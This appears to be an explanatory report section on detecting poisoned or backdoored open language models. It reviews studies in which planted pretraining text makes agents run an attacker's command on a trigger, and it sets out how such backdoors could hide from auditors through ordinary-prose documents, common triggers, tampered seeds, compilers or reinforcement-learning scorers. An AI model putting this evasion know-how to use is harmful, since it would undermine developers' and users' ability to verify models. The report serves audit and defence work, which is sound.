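In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor survives post-training. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it planted, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They gave each agent 32 tries at every request and counted the requests on which it issued the attacker's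 command at least once.

When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command on 92.7 per cent of requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 per cent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests, even in the largest model. With 2,500 planted documents, that string still worked on 1.4 per cent of requests, but this was a single run, and the rate was only 0.8 per cent with 20 times as much planted text. The results at the lowest amounts are therefore too noisy to show where the attack stops working.

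Larger models can retain less of a planted behaviour than smaller ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with a design like Olmo 3's on text that favoured one company over a rival. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. The behaviour and the post-training both differed from those in the agent experiment, so either could explain the opposite trend.

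It is also uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough in a much larger corpus. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of fully open models in pairs, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with known passages planted in it. With the same number of planted copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the passages less well than models trained on 100 billion. By contrast, when Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the training text for their two smaller model sizes, the attack worked about equally well. This may be because other text interferes less with learning a rare trigger than with memorising a planted biography, which resembles many others. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the sensitivity of OLMo-style models to poison depended on model size and stage of training.

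### Why reading a random sample fails

OLMo 2's training data contains about 3.16 billion documents. If k of N documents are planted, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes at least one is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ.

The table applies this to the amounts of planted text used in the experiments. The last two rows use the planted text's share of tokens as its share of documents.

| Planted documents | Share of the corpus | Chance of one in a sample of 10,000 | Chance of one in a sample of 1 million | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
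|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 12.7 million | 0.08% | 8% | 38 million |
| 2,500 | 1 in 1.27 million | 0.8% | 55% | 3.8 million |
| 32,000 (0.001%) | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | more than 99% | 300,000 |
| 3.2 million (0.1%) | 1 in 1,000 | more than 99% | more than 99% | 3,000 |

At one minute per document, one person would need about 300 working years to read 38 million documents. OLMo 2's corpus is roughly 18 times the size of the largest corpus in the Souly experiments, so an attacker might need to plant more than 250 documents. Even with ten times as many planted, the reading would still take about 30 years.

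If an attacker had poisoned 0.1 per cent of the corpus, a sample of 3,000 documents would probably contain a planted one, but an auditor reading the sample might not recognise it. Hu and colleagues tested planted documents that showed a conversation with the backdoor in action, and others that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary technical prose. The ordinary prose worked much better (92.7 per cent against 3.2 per cent for the file-path trigger in the largest model), and a reader is also more likely to overlook it.

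### When the auditor knows the trigger

An auditor who knows the trigger can find every document that contains it in under a second, even if only one document in 3 billion does. If the trigger is a rare string, the list will be short enough to read.

An ordinary trigger, such as a file path, is harder to search for. The file-path backdoor worked almost equally well on paths from the planted documents and on new ones (92.2 and 92.0 per cent at one stage of post-training). If a user reported one of the new paths, an exact search for it might find nothing. The auditor would have to search for a part that all the paths share. That search would also match many harmless documents, so the auditor would then have to narrow the results with a second phrase, such as part of the command.

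Before planting passages in the training corpus for Hubble, Wei and colleagues searched it for existing copies and removed the documents that matched, so that they would know exactly how many copies each model trained on. This came to 7,540 documents, less than 0.002 per cent of the corpus, and a manual check found few false matches. Some short passages matched too much unrelated text, so the team dropped those passages instead. These results show that exact search can be precise, but not how many reworded copies it misses.

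Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite web text for training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted nonsense strings but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. An auditor who searched the final corpus for a claim's original wording could miss the claim even though the model had learned it.

The trigger may also be missing from the corpus. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes training text that taught a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the text. Finding no match for a trigger is therefore good evidence that nobody planted that exact phrase, but it does not show that the corpus is free of planted text.

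### When the auditor knows only the behaviour

Often somebody notices strange behaviour without knowing what triggers it. Exact search then helps only if the behaviour includes fixed text. The entries below are inferences from how the researchers wrote their planted documents, not measured search results.

| Behaviour | What the auditor can look for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an attacker's program | the web address in the command | nearly all the planted documents |
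| Repeats private instructions | documents that repeat a long passage | planted documents among many innocent ones |
| Produces gibberish | highly improbable text, since the gibberish differs each time | planted documents and other damaged text |
| Switches to German | documents that change language partway | planted documents among translations and language lessons |
| Favours one company | the companies' names | far too many ordinary documents |

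When there is no fixed text to search for, data attribution offers another approach. It estimates how much each training passage contributed to a behaviour. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) starts from a few examples of bad output, perhaps from user reports, and scores each training passage by gradient similarity. In its simplest form the score is

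influence(z, y) ≈ g(z) · g(y),

where z is a training passage, y is an example of the bad behaviour, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on each. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the score is high, and a training step on z would also make y more likely. The researchers found that the basic method often works poorly when the bad outputs are long, and their own version tries to reduce the noise.

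The computation required is a serious obstacle. Calculating a passage's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it, so scoring a whole corpus at one checkpoint would take about as much as rerunning the training. OLMoTrace describes influence functions, a more elaborate attribution method, as intractable for trillions of tokens.

An auditor can use checkpoints and data order to narrow the search. They could test each of Pythia's checkpoints for the behaviour, find the interval in which it first appears, and score only the text from that interval, using about 0.7 per cent of the compute of the run. If an attacker's 250 documents were spread evenly over training, the interval would contain only one or two of them. Even one might reveal the trigger, and an exact search for it would then find the rest.

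This approach is less reliable when the behaviour builds up gradually. The interval in which it becomes visible may contain no planted documents, so the auditor should also score documents from some earlier intervals.

### When the auditor knows neither

An auditor with no particular suspicion has to look for text that seems out of place. Filters can find the crudest kinds of poison. In *Winter Soldier*, a standard quality classifier labelled every planted text as low quality. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether filters would catch their planted documents. They expect that a filter for improbable text could catch the gibberish ones, but think most filters would miss those promoting a product or repeating instructions, which were in normal English.

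Graf and colleagues did measure how planted text fares in a modern filtering process. They simulated planting short questions and answers in the comment sections of web pages, then ran the pages through filters from Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page would reach the final corpus by multiplying three rates:

3.4% of pages with comments × 71.9% surviving text extraction × 5.5% surviving the filters ≈ 0.13%.

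The filters removed most pages with comments, whether planted or natural. Of the pages with natural comments, 7.2 per cent survived, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. The filters were designed to judge quality, and they did almost nothing to separate malicious comments from natural ones.

A filter that missed most of the planted documents could still be useful to an auditor, who needs to find only one. A developer who wants to prevent a backdoor, however, has to remove nearly all of them. If an attacker planted 5,000 documents and a filter removed 95 per cent, the remaining 250 could still be enough to create the backdoor. Hu and colleagues make this argument for near-perfect filters, although they didn't test any.

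False alarms make planted text hard for an auditor to find. Suppose a filter flags all 250 planted documents in OLMo 2's corpus and 1 per cent of the rest. The auditor would have to examine almost 32 million documents, of which about one in 127,000 would be planted. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would leave more than 300,000 documents to examine.

Planted documents may share an unusual phrase, so an auditor might look for phrases that appear in a few hundred documents. Legal notices, website menus and popular quotations would also match. The auditor would have many phrases to search, since the 5 trillion tokens that the infini-gram team indexed contain at least 2 quadrillion different phrases. The auditor could discard common boilerplate and concentrate on phrases near commands or instructions, but might discard the planted text too.

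### Scoring detection on known text

Researchers need models trained on known planted text to tell whether a detection method works, and Hubble provides them. Its eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions in the training data for half of them. They chose at random how many copies of each to plant, from 0 to 256. The planted text came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger.

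They used the suite to score membership tests, which use a model's predictions to estimate whether it trained on a given passage. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a test ranks a random planted passage above a random unplanted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best of four tests for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies planted | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Test questions |
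|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These scores suggest that an auditor who looks for passages the model has memorized unusually well could find poison repeated dozens of times, but not 250 different poisoned documents that each appear once.

Testing a group of documents together is more powerful. With normally distributed scores, an AUC of 0.55 means that planted passages score about 0.18 standard deviations higher than others on average. For 250 passages, that difference would be

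0.18 × √250 ≈ 2.8

standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. But the auditor would first need to have identified the 250 suspects.

Memorization also depends on when the text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues planted text only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized it. Text planted only in the last quarter was memorized more strongly than the same text spread over the whole run. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the data from the end of training. For a model like K2 Horizon, the developer published pipelines for that data instead of the text itself.

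Hubble could also be used to test filters. A researcher could run a filter on the corpus without knowing which passages were planted, then count how many of them it found and how many other passages it wrongly flagged. Most of Hubble's planted text is harmless and well written, so it would be harder to find than gibberish. However, the planted text contains no backdoors.

### From a suspicious document to a cause

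A suspicious document does not prove an attack by the developer. Someone else may have posted it online, or it may be an innocent oddity that had no effect on the model.

The clearest test is to remove the suspicious documents and retrain the model. EleutherAI did not withdraw Pythia after the best-known dispute over material in these corpora, which concerned pirated books in the Pile. Critics had objected to the use of the books, not to any behaviour they caused. EleutherAI also used the standard Pile to train the two small models it put online in February 2026.

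Retraining a large model after removing the planted documents takes a lot of compute. Starting from a checkpoint saves little of it if the documents are scattered at random, because the first one probably appears near the beginning of the run.

Adding the documents to a clean model takes much less compute. The Pythia-6.9B experiments used runs of 100 to 300 steps, at most about 0.2 per cent of the original training. An auditor could take an earlier checkpoint without the behaviour and train two copies further, one on ordinary text mixed with the suspicious documents and the other on ordinary text alone. If only the first copy developed the behaviour, that would show the documents can cause it. They would still be only a likely explanation for the released model's behaviour, because a short run with concentrated poison differs from a long run with the same documents spread far apart.

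## What could still be hidden in the code, the random choices or the published files?

A model trained on harmless data can still be harmful, because someone could alter it through the training software, the random choices, post-training or the published files. The table lists the released items that let an auditor check each of these, and what the checks do not rule out.

| Where | Released items that allow a check | What remains unchecked |
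|---|---|---|
| Training code and libraries | source code and a list of exact library versions | edits on the developer's machines; libraries available only in compiled form |
| Starting weights | step-0 checkpoint, seed and initialization code | how the developer chose the seed |
| Data order | the order itself, the shuffling code and the seed | any order that the developer arranged by hand |
| Post-training | example answers, prompts, scoring code and a checkpoint from each stage | text that the model generated during training, if nobody saved it |
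| Format conversion | the weights in both formats and the conversion script | tokenizer and settings files |
| Download | the developer's signature or hash | everything that happened before signing |

### Training code and the software beneath it

An auditor can read the published training code, but the developer may have run a different version. Suppose the real code had an extra line that added one planted passage to every 500th batch. Over Pythia's 143,000 steps, that would add 286 passages, more than the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the auditor replayed 1,000 steps with the published code, the replay would include about a million passages and miss only two planted ones. The additions that Choi and colleagues detected by replay were far larger. Unless the arithmetic was exactly reproducible, rounding differences would probably hide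 the effect of the extra line.

Libraries raise the same problem. The 2025 conference paper *Position* lists training on a vulnerable version of a framework among the supply-chain risks of open models. In the README copy on Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI tells users to build their own container, a package that holds a program and its libraries. A new build may fetch different library versions than EleutherAI used, so a saved copy of the original container would be better evidence.

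Even a perfect copy of the source code may not show everything the compiled program does. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to hide a change in a compiler, the program that turns source code into a file a computer can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result would also accept a password he knew. A second change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling the altered version once, he could delete the changes from the source, and every later compiler built with that one would still contain them. Thompson warned that the same trick would work in other software that handles programs and in hardware microcode, where it would be even harder to detect.

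In training, the equivalent would be a mathematics library that detected a training job and slightly altered the gradients. Anyone who reran the published code with the same library would get the same alteration, so even reproducing the published weights bit for bit would not reveal it.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

In a reproducible build, many parties compile the same source and check that the hash of their result matches the hash of the distributed file. If the hashes match, nobody added anything on the developer's build machine, unless they all used the same altered compiler and so got the same altered file.

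Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answers Thompson with a second compiler. He published the method in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. In the simplest case, a compiler A comes with source code s, and its developer says that A is the result of compiling s with A itself. The auditor takes an unrelated compiler T and:

1. compiles s with T, which gives a new compiler X;
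2. compiles s again with X, which gives Y;
3. compares Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A normally differ as files, because T produces different machine instructions. But they follow the same source code, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and Y should equal A. An attacker would have to subvert T as well to escape notice, and the auditor can choose T after the attack. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate attack.

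If a compiler passes the test, people can judge it by reading its source code, but it could still be harmful. Wheeler cites a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly inserted calls into programs to make them report usage data. His test would not normally catch such a feature.

### Where training differs from compiling

Training resembles compiling in one important respect, because both turn a public recipe into a file that people cannot easily read. If an auditor follows the recipe and gets a file that matches the published one, the recipe accounts for that file. Training software is also ordinary software, so an auditor can apply Wheeler's method to the compilers that built it. The method requires source code, so it can't be used on Nvidia's main library for matrix multiplication, which Nvidia distributes in compiled form.

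The comparison fails mainly because rounding keeps most training runs from giving bit-identical output. Wheeler's method requires a compiler that gives the same output every time, which he calls a relatively easy condition to meet, so even one unexplained bit is a reason to investigate. Nearly every weight may differ in a retrained model, and a small malicious change could fit within the difference that the auditor allows.

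Training also has no equivalent of Wheeler's second compilation, which removes the differences between X and A. That step is possible because X is itself a compiler and can compile the source again. A trained language model does not train its successor from the same recipe, so any differences caused by using different training software remain in the final weights.

A language model's "source" is also much harder to review than a compiler's code, because it includes trillions of tokens of training data, and planted text is difficult to find among them.

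Open-1B comes closest to a reproducible build, since parties with different hardware could compare hashes. But they would all use Gensyn's RepOps library, and an alteration to it could change all their results in the same way. A second library, written by people outside Gensyn to follow the same arithmetic, would provide an independent check, as Wheeler's second compiler does.

Even without identical output, an auditor can investigate a known behaviour by comparing models trained with different software. Ai2 trained its twin OLMo models on AMD and Nvidia chips. If only the Nvidia model responded to a certain trigger, the auditor could check the Nvidia libraries, as well as the models' differences in starting weights and batch size.

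### What a dishonest choice of random numbers can hide

The starting weights are random numbers, so an auditor has no reason to expect any pattern in them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can exploit this to hide a backdoor in some kinds of classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoor lets the holder of a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly changing the input.

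The black-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns auditors who can only run the model. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, a trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier that no efficient test of the model's answers will detect. The backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning a suspect model may not remove it. However, they did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

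The white-box result is more troubling for fully open models. If the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, no efficient test can distinguish the model from one trained honestly, even if the auditor has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

This result covers only two types of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights stay random. For networks built on random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For random ReLU networks, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small, fully connected group of points planted in a random graph. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, because developers normally go on to train all of a network's weights. They leave open whether such a backdoor could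 survive that training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with many layers. Again the trainer changes only the random numbers in the first layer. Their backdoor lets its holder find very different inputs that give almost the same output, which nobody else can efficiently do under standard cryptographic assumptions. Even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor detect it. If the first layer reduces n input numbers to m, the distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by at most about

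√(m/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and m = 100, that is 1 per cent. An auditor who had to decide whether a model was honest or backdoored, with even odds at the start, would be right at most about 50.5 per cent of the time.

Here too, the first layer must keep its initial values, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Ordinary language models break the first condition, because pretraining adjusts all their layers. Bogdanov and colleagues say that another team has extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but with cryptographic tools that are still far from practical. That method requires even honestly trained models to contain disguised programs, which would look very odd in Pythia. So no one has proved or ruled out that a dishonestly chosen seed could hide a backdoor in a model like Pythia or OLMo.

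Planting text in the training data gives an attacker less of this secrecy. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered backdoors whose trigger is a general rule, such as a writing style. Kaneko proved that an attacker cannot make the rule impossible to work out if it enters training only through labelled examples, because a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. Results from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

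Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule and assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. An auditor who does not know that a backdoor exists has no such examples. But the result does mean that a cryptographically hidden rule has to get into the model another way, such as through tampered random numbers or direct edits to the weights, and an auditor can check for some of these with little effort.

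### Why a publicly fixed seed helps

Neither publishing the starting weights nor testing whether they look random, as Jia and colleagues do, solves the problem. The white-box result holds even when the auditor can read the random numbers, and planted weights can look random too.

A better check is to regenerate the initial weights from the seed. For Pythia, an auditor can run the initialization code with EleutherAI's seed, 1234, and compare the result with the step-0 checkpoint. This requires no training and should take minutes for the smaller models, though the auditor may need the same type of hardware to get the same random numbers.

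A match is valuable because a seed is short. Suppose a backdoor needed 1,000 particular weights to be positive or negative in a set pattern. A developer could easily write such weights directly, but finding a seed that generated them would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, attempts on average, and a 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values. A match therefore rules out most deliberate patterns, as long as the developer used a standard random-number generator rather than one designed to produce the pattern.

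The developer could still try several seeds and publish the most useful one. If an unwanted behaviour appears by chance in a fraction p of runs, the chance of getting it at least once in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a behaviour appears in 1 per cent of runs, a developer who tries 100 random seeds has a 63 per cent chance of getting it at least once. With one fixed seed, the chance stays at 1 per cent. Few developers could afford 100 full runs of a large model, but a developer could instead do many short runs and continue the one they liked best.

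Pythia's seed is the default in GPT-NeoX, so EleutherAI probably did not search for a convenient value. But a dishonest developer who knows the seed in advance could still adjust the code or data until the result was favourable. To prevent this, the developer should commit to the code and data before anyone knows the seed. For example, it could publish hashes of both on Monday and take the seed from a public lottery on Tuesday. It should also set a rule in advance for choosing a new seed after a failed run, because otherwise it could pick one itself at every restart.

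Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three other ways to secure the random numbers. The auditor can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several parties can generate them jointly, which works if at least one is honest. They add that checking the computation is most useful when the trainer only supplies computing power. Securing training is much harder when the trainer also designs the method, as developers of fully open models do.

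The seed also determines the data order. Models remember text from late in training best, so a developer who could choose the order might put planted documents near the end. If the order were random, the chance that 250 planted documents all fell in the last quarter of the run would be about one in 10¹⁵⁰. EleutherAI publishes its files in the shuffled order, so an auditor can run the shuffling code with the seed and compare the result with those files. Memory tests can then show whether training followed that order. Developers also make some ordering choices openly, such as saving their best text for mid-training. The seed doesn't determine these, so the auditor has to judge them separately.

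### Post-training

Supervised post-training, which trains the model on example answers, is the easiest part of post-training to check because the text exists before the run starts. An auditor with the files, their order and the training state can replay the run, as with pretraining. But developers often publish less of this material, as with K2 Horizon.

Reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore writes most of the training text during the run. If one word of an answer differs in a rerun, the rest of that answer may change, then its score, then the weights, and then every later answer.

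Saving the generated answers and their scores would avoid much of this difficulty, because an auditor could then check three things separately:

- *The scores.* The auditor runs the published scoring code on the saved answers. If the scorer is a program that checks solutions to mathematics problems, the results should match exactly.
- *The answers.* The auditor calculates how probable each answer was under the nearest checkpoint. An answer that somebody inserted by hand should often look improbable.
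- *The weights.* The auditor replays the training steps on the saved answers and scores, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Storage should not be a serious obstacle. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each take 40 gigabytes at four bytes a token, which is less than the 64 gigabytes needed for one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format.

The scoring method can itself contain the backdoor. For example, a hidden rule could give extra points to insecure code whenever the prompt included a trigger phrase. An auditor could not find this rule in the prompts or the final weights, but could find it in the scoring code, unless the scorer was a closed model. Kaneko's proof also covers poisoned preference data, so an attacker who poisoned only that data could not make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to learn.

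Rerunning reinforcement learning can also take a lot of computing. According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs after releasing Olmo 3. One machine with eight such GPUs would need about 19 months to repeat that extension alone. Ai2 names the dataset, Dolci-Think-RL, and says it is releasing the whole development process. An auditor should check whether the release includes the answers the model generated during those 21 days as well as the prompts.

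An auditor who already knows about a strange behaviour can start with much less work. Ai2 publishes separate models from several stages of Olmo 3's post-training. If the behaviour is absent after supervised training and present after reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning probably introduced it or brought it out. The auditor can then concentrate on that stage's prompts, scoring code and logs.

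### Conversion between file formats

Developers often train a model in one file format and publish it in another. EleutherAI trained Pythia with GPT-NeoX and released it in both the original format and Hugging Face's. Conversion mostly copies and rearranges numbers, so an auditor can require the values to match exactly. If the conversion script changes the precision, the auditor can apply the same rounding before comparing.

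The tokenizer files need a separate check, because a changed tokenizer can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. EleutherAI could not explain why some users get the wrong tokenizer files after converting a Pythia model, and advises them to copy the published ones. The cause is probably harmless, but copying the published files does not verify them. An auditor could tokenize part of the Pile with the published tokenizer and compare the result with the tokenized text from Pythia's training. This would check how the tokenizer handles ordinary text, but not special tokens absent from that text.

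Many users download a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Quantization changes nearly every number, so comparing the quantized files directly with the originals is not much use. The auditor has to rerun the quantization with the same program and settings, which the developer should publish. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model again after quantization, fine-tuning or any other change.

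A model file can also contain ordinary malicious code. The coalition mentions organisations that might ban models in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a user opens the file. Comparing weights would not reveal such code.

### Signatures and bills of materials

A signature protects a model on its way from the developer to the user. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. In the announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out that sites such as Hugging Face do not show that an uploaded model matches what the developer meant to train.

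The tool hashes the files in a release, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the list. The user's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how users also specify whose signature they expect, because a stranger could validly sign altered files.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the training was honest. If EleutherAI had signed the mislabelled Pythia-14M, the signature would have been valid throughout the years when the model had the wrong training data. A signature also can't reveal changes made before signing. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible. Signing every checkpoint as the software saves it would leave less opportunity for such a change.

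Developers can also sign statements about how they made a model, such as which dataset they used. The coalition says that users then rely on the signer's word. Someone has to discover that a statement is false, but the signature then proves who made it, which may deter some dishonest developers.

Google (2023) acknowledges that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model, and proposes adding SLSA, a software standard under which the build platform produces a signed record of all the inputs. For training, such a record would be much better evidence if an independent computing provider ran the platform. The auditor would then have to trust that provider, but a dishonest developer could not write the record alone.

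A software bill of materials is a formal record of what a program contains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) discusses extending the idea to AI. One proposal comes from OpenWALDO, a project that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, launched in August 2026 with sponsorship from his company, CIQ. According to the launch statement on GlobeNewswire (2026), the project is building a shared collection of training text and the tools to use it, but not models.

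Each model's bill of materials in OpenWALDO is meant to link the selected text, its licences, the starting weights, the training runs and the released files, with hashes identifying the exact data. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the list should serve as evidence of the content needed to rebuild the model from scratch. An auditor could use hashes of the training text and starting weights to check quickly whether a rerun was using the right files. The auditor would also want the seed, the data order and the exact library versions, which the project's summary does not name separately.

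Hashes cannot reveal training data that the developer left off the list. A developer could list a million harmless documents, give the correct hash for each, and also train on 250 documents that it didn't list.

OpenWALDO also expects companies to add their own proprietary data to the shared collection. An auditor could not search that private data. OpenWALDO's organisers say the resulting models would have a clear, auditable line back to their sources, but this could be true only of the public text.
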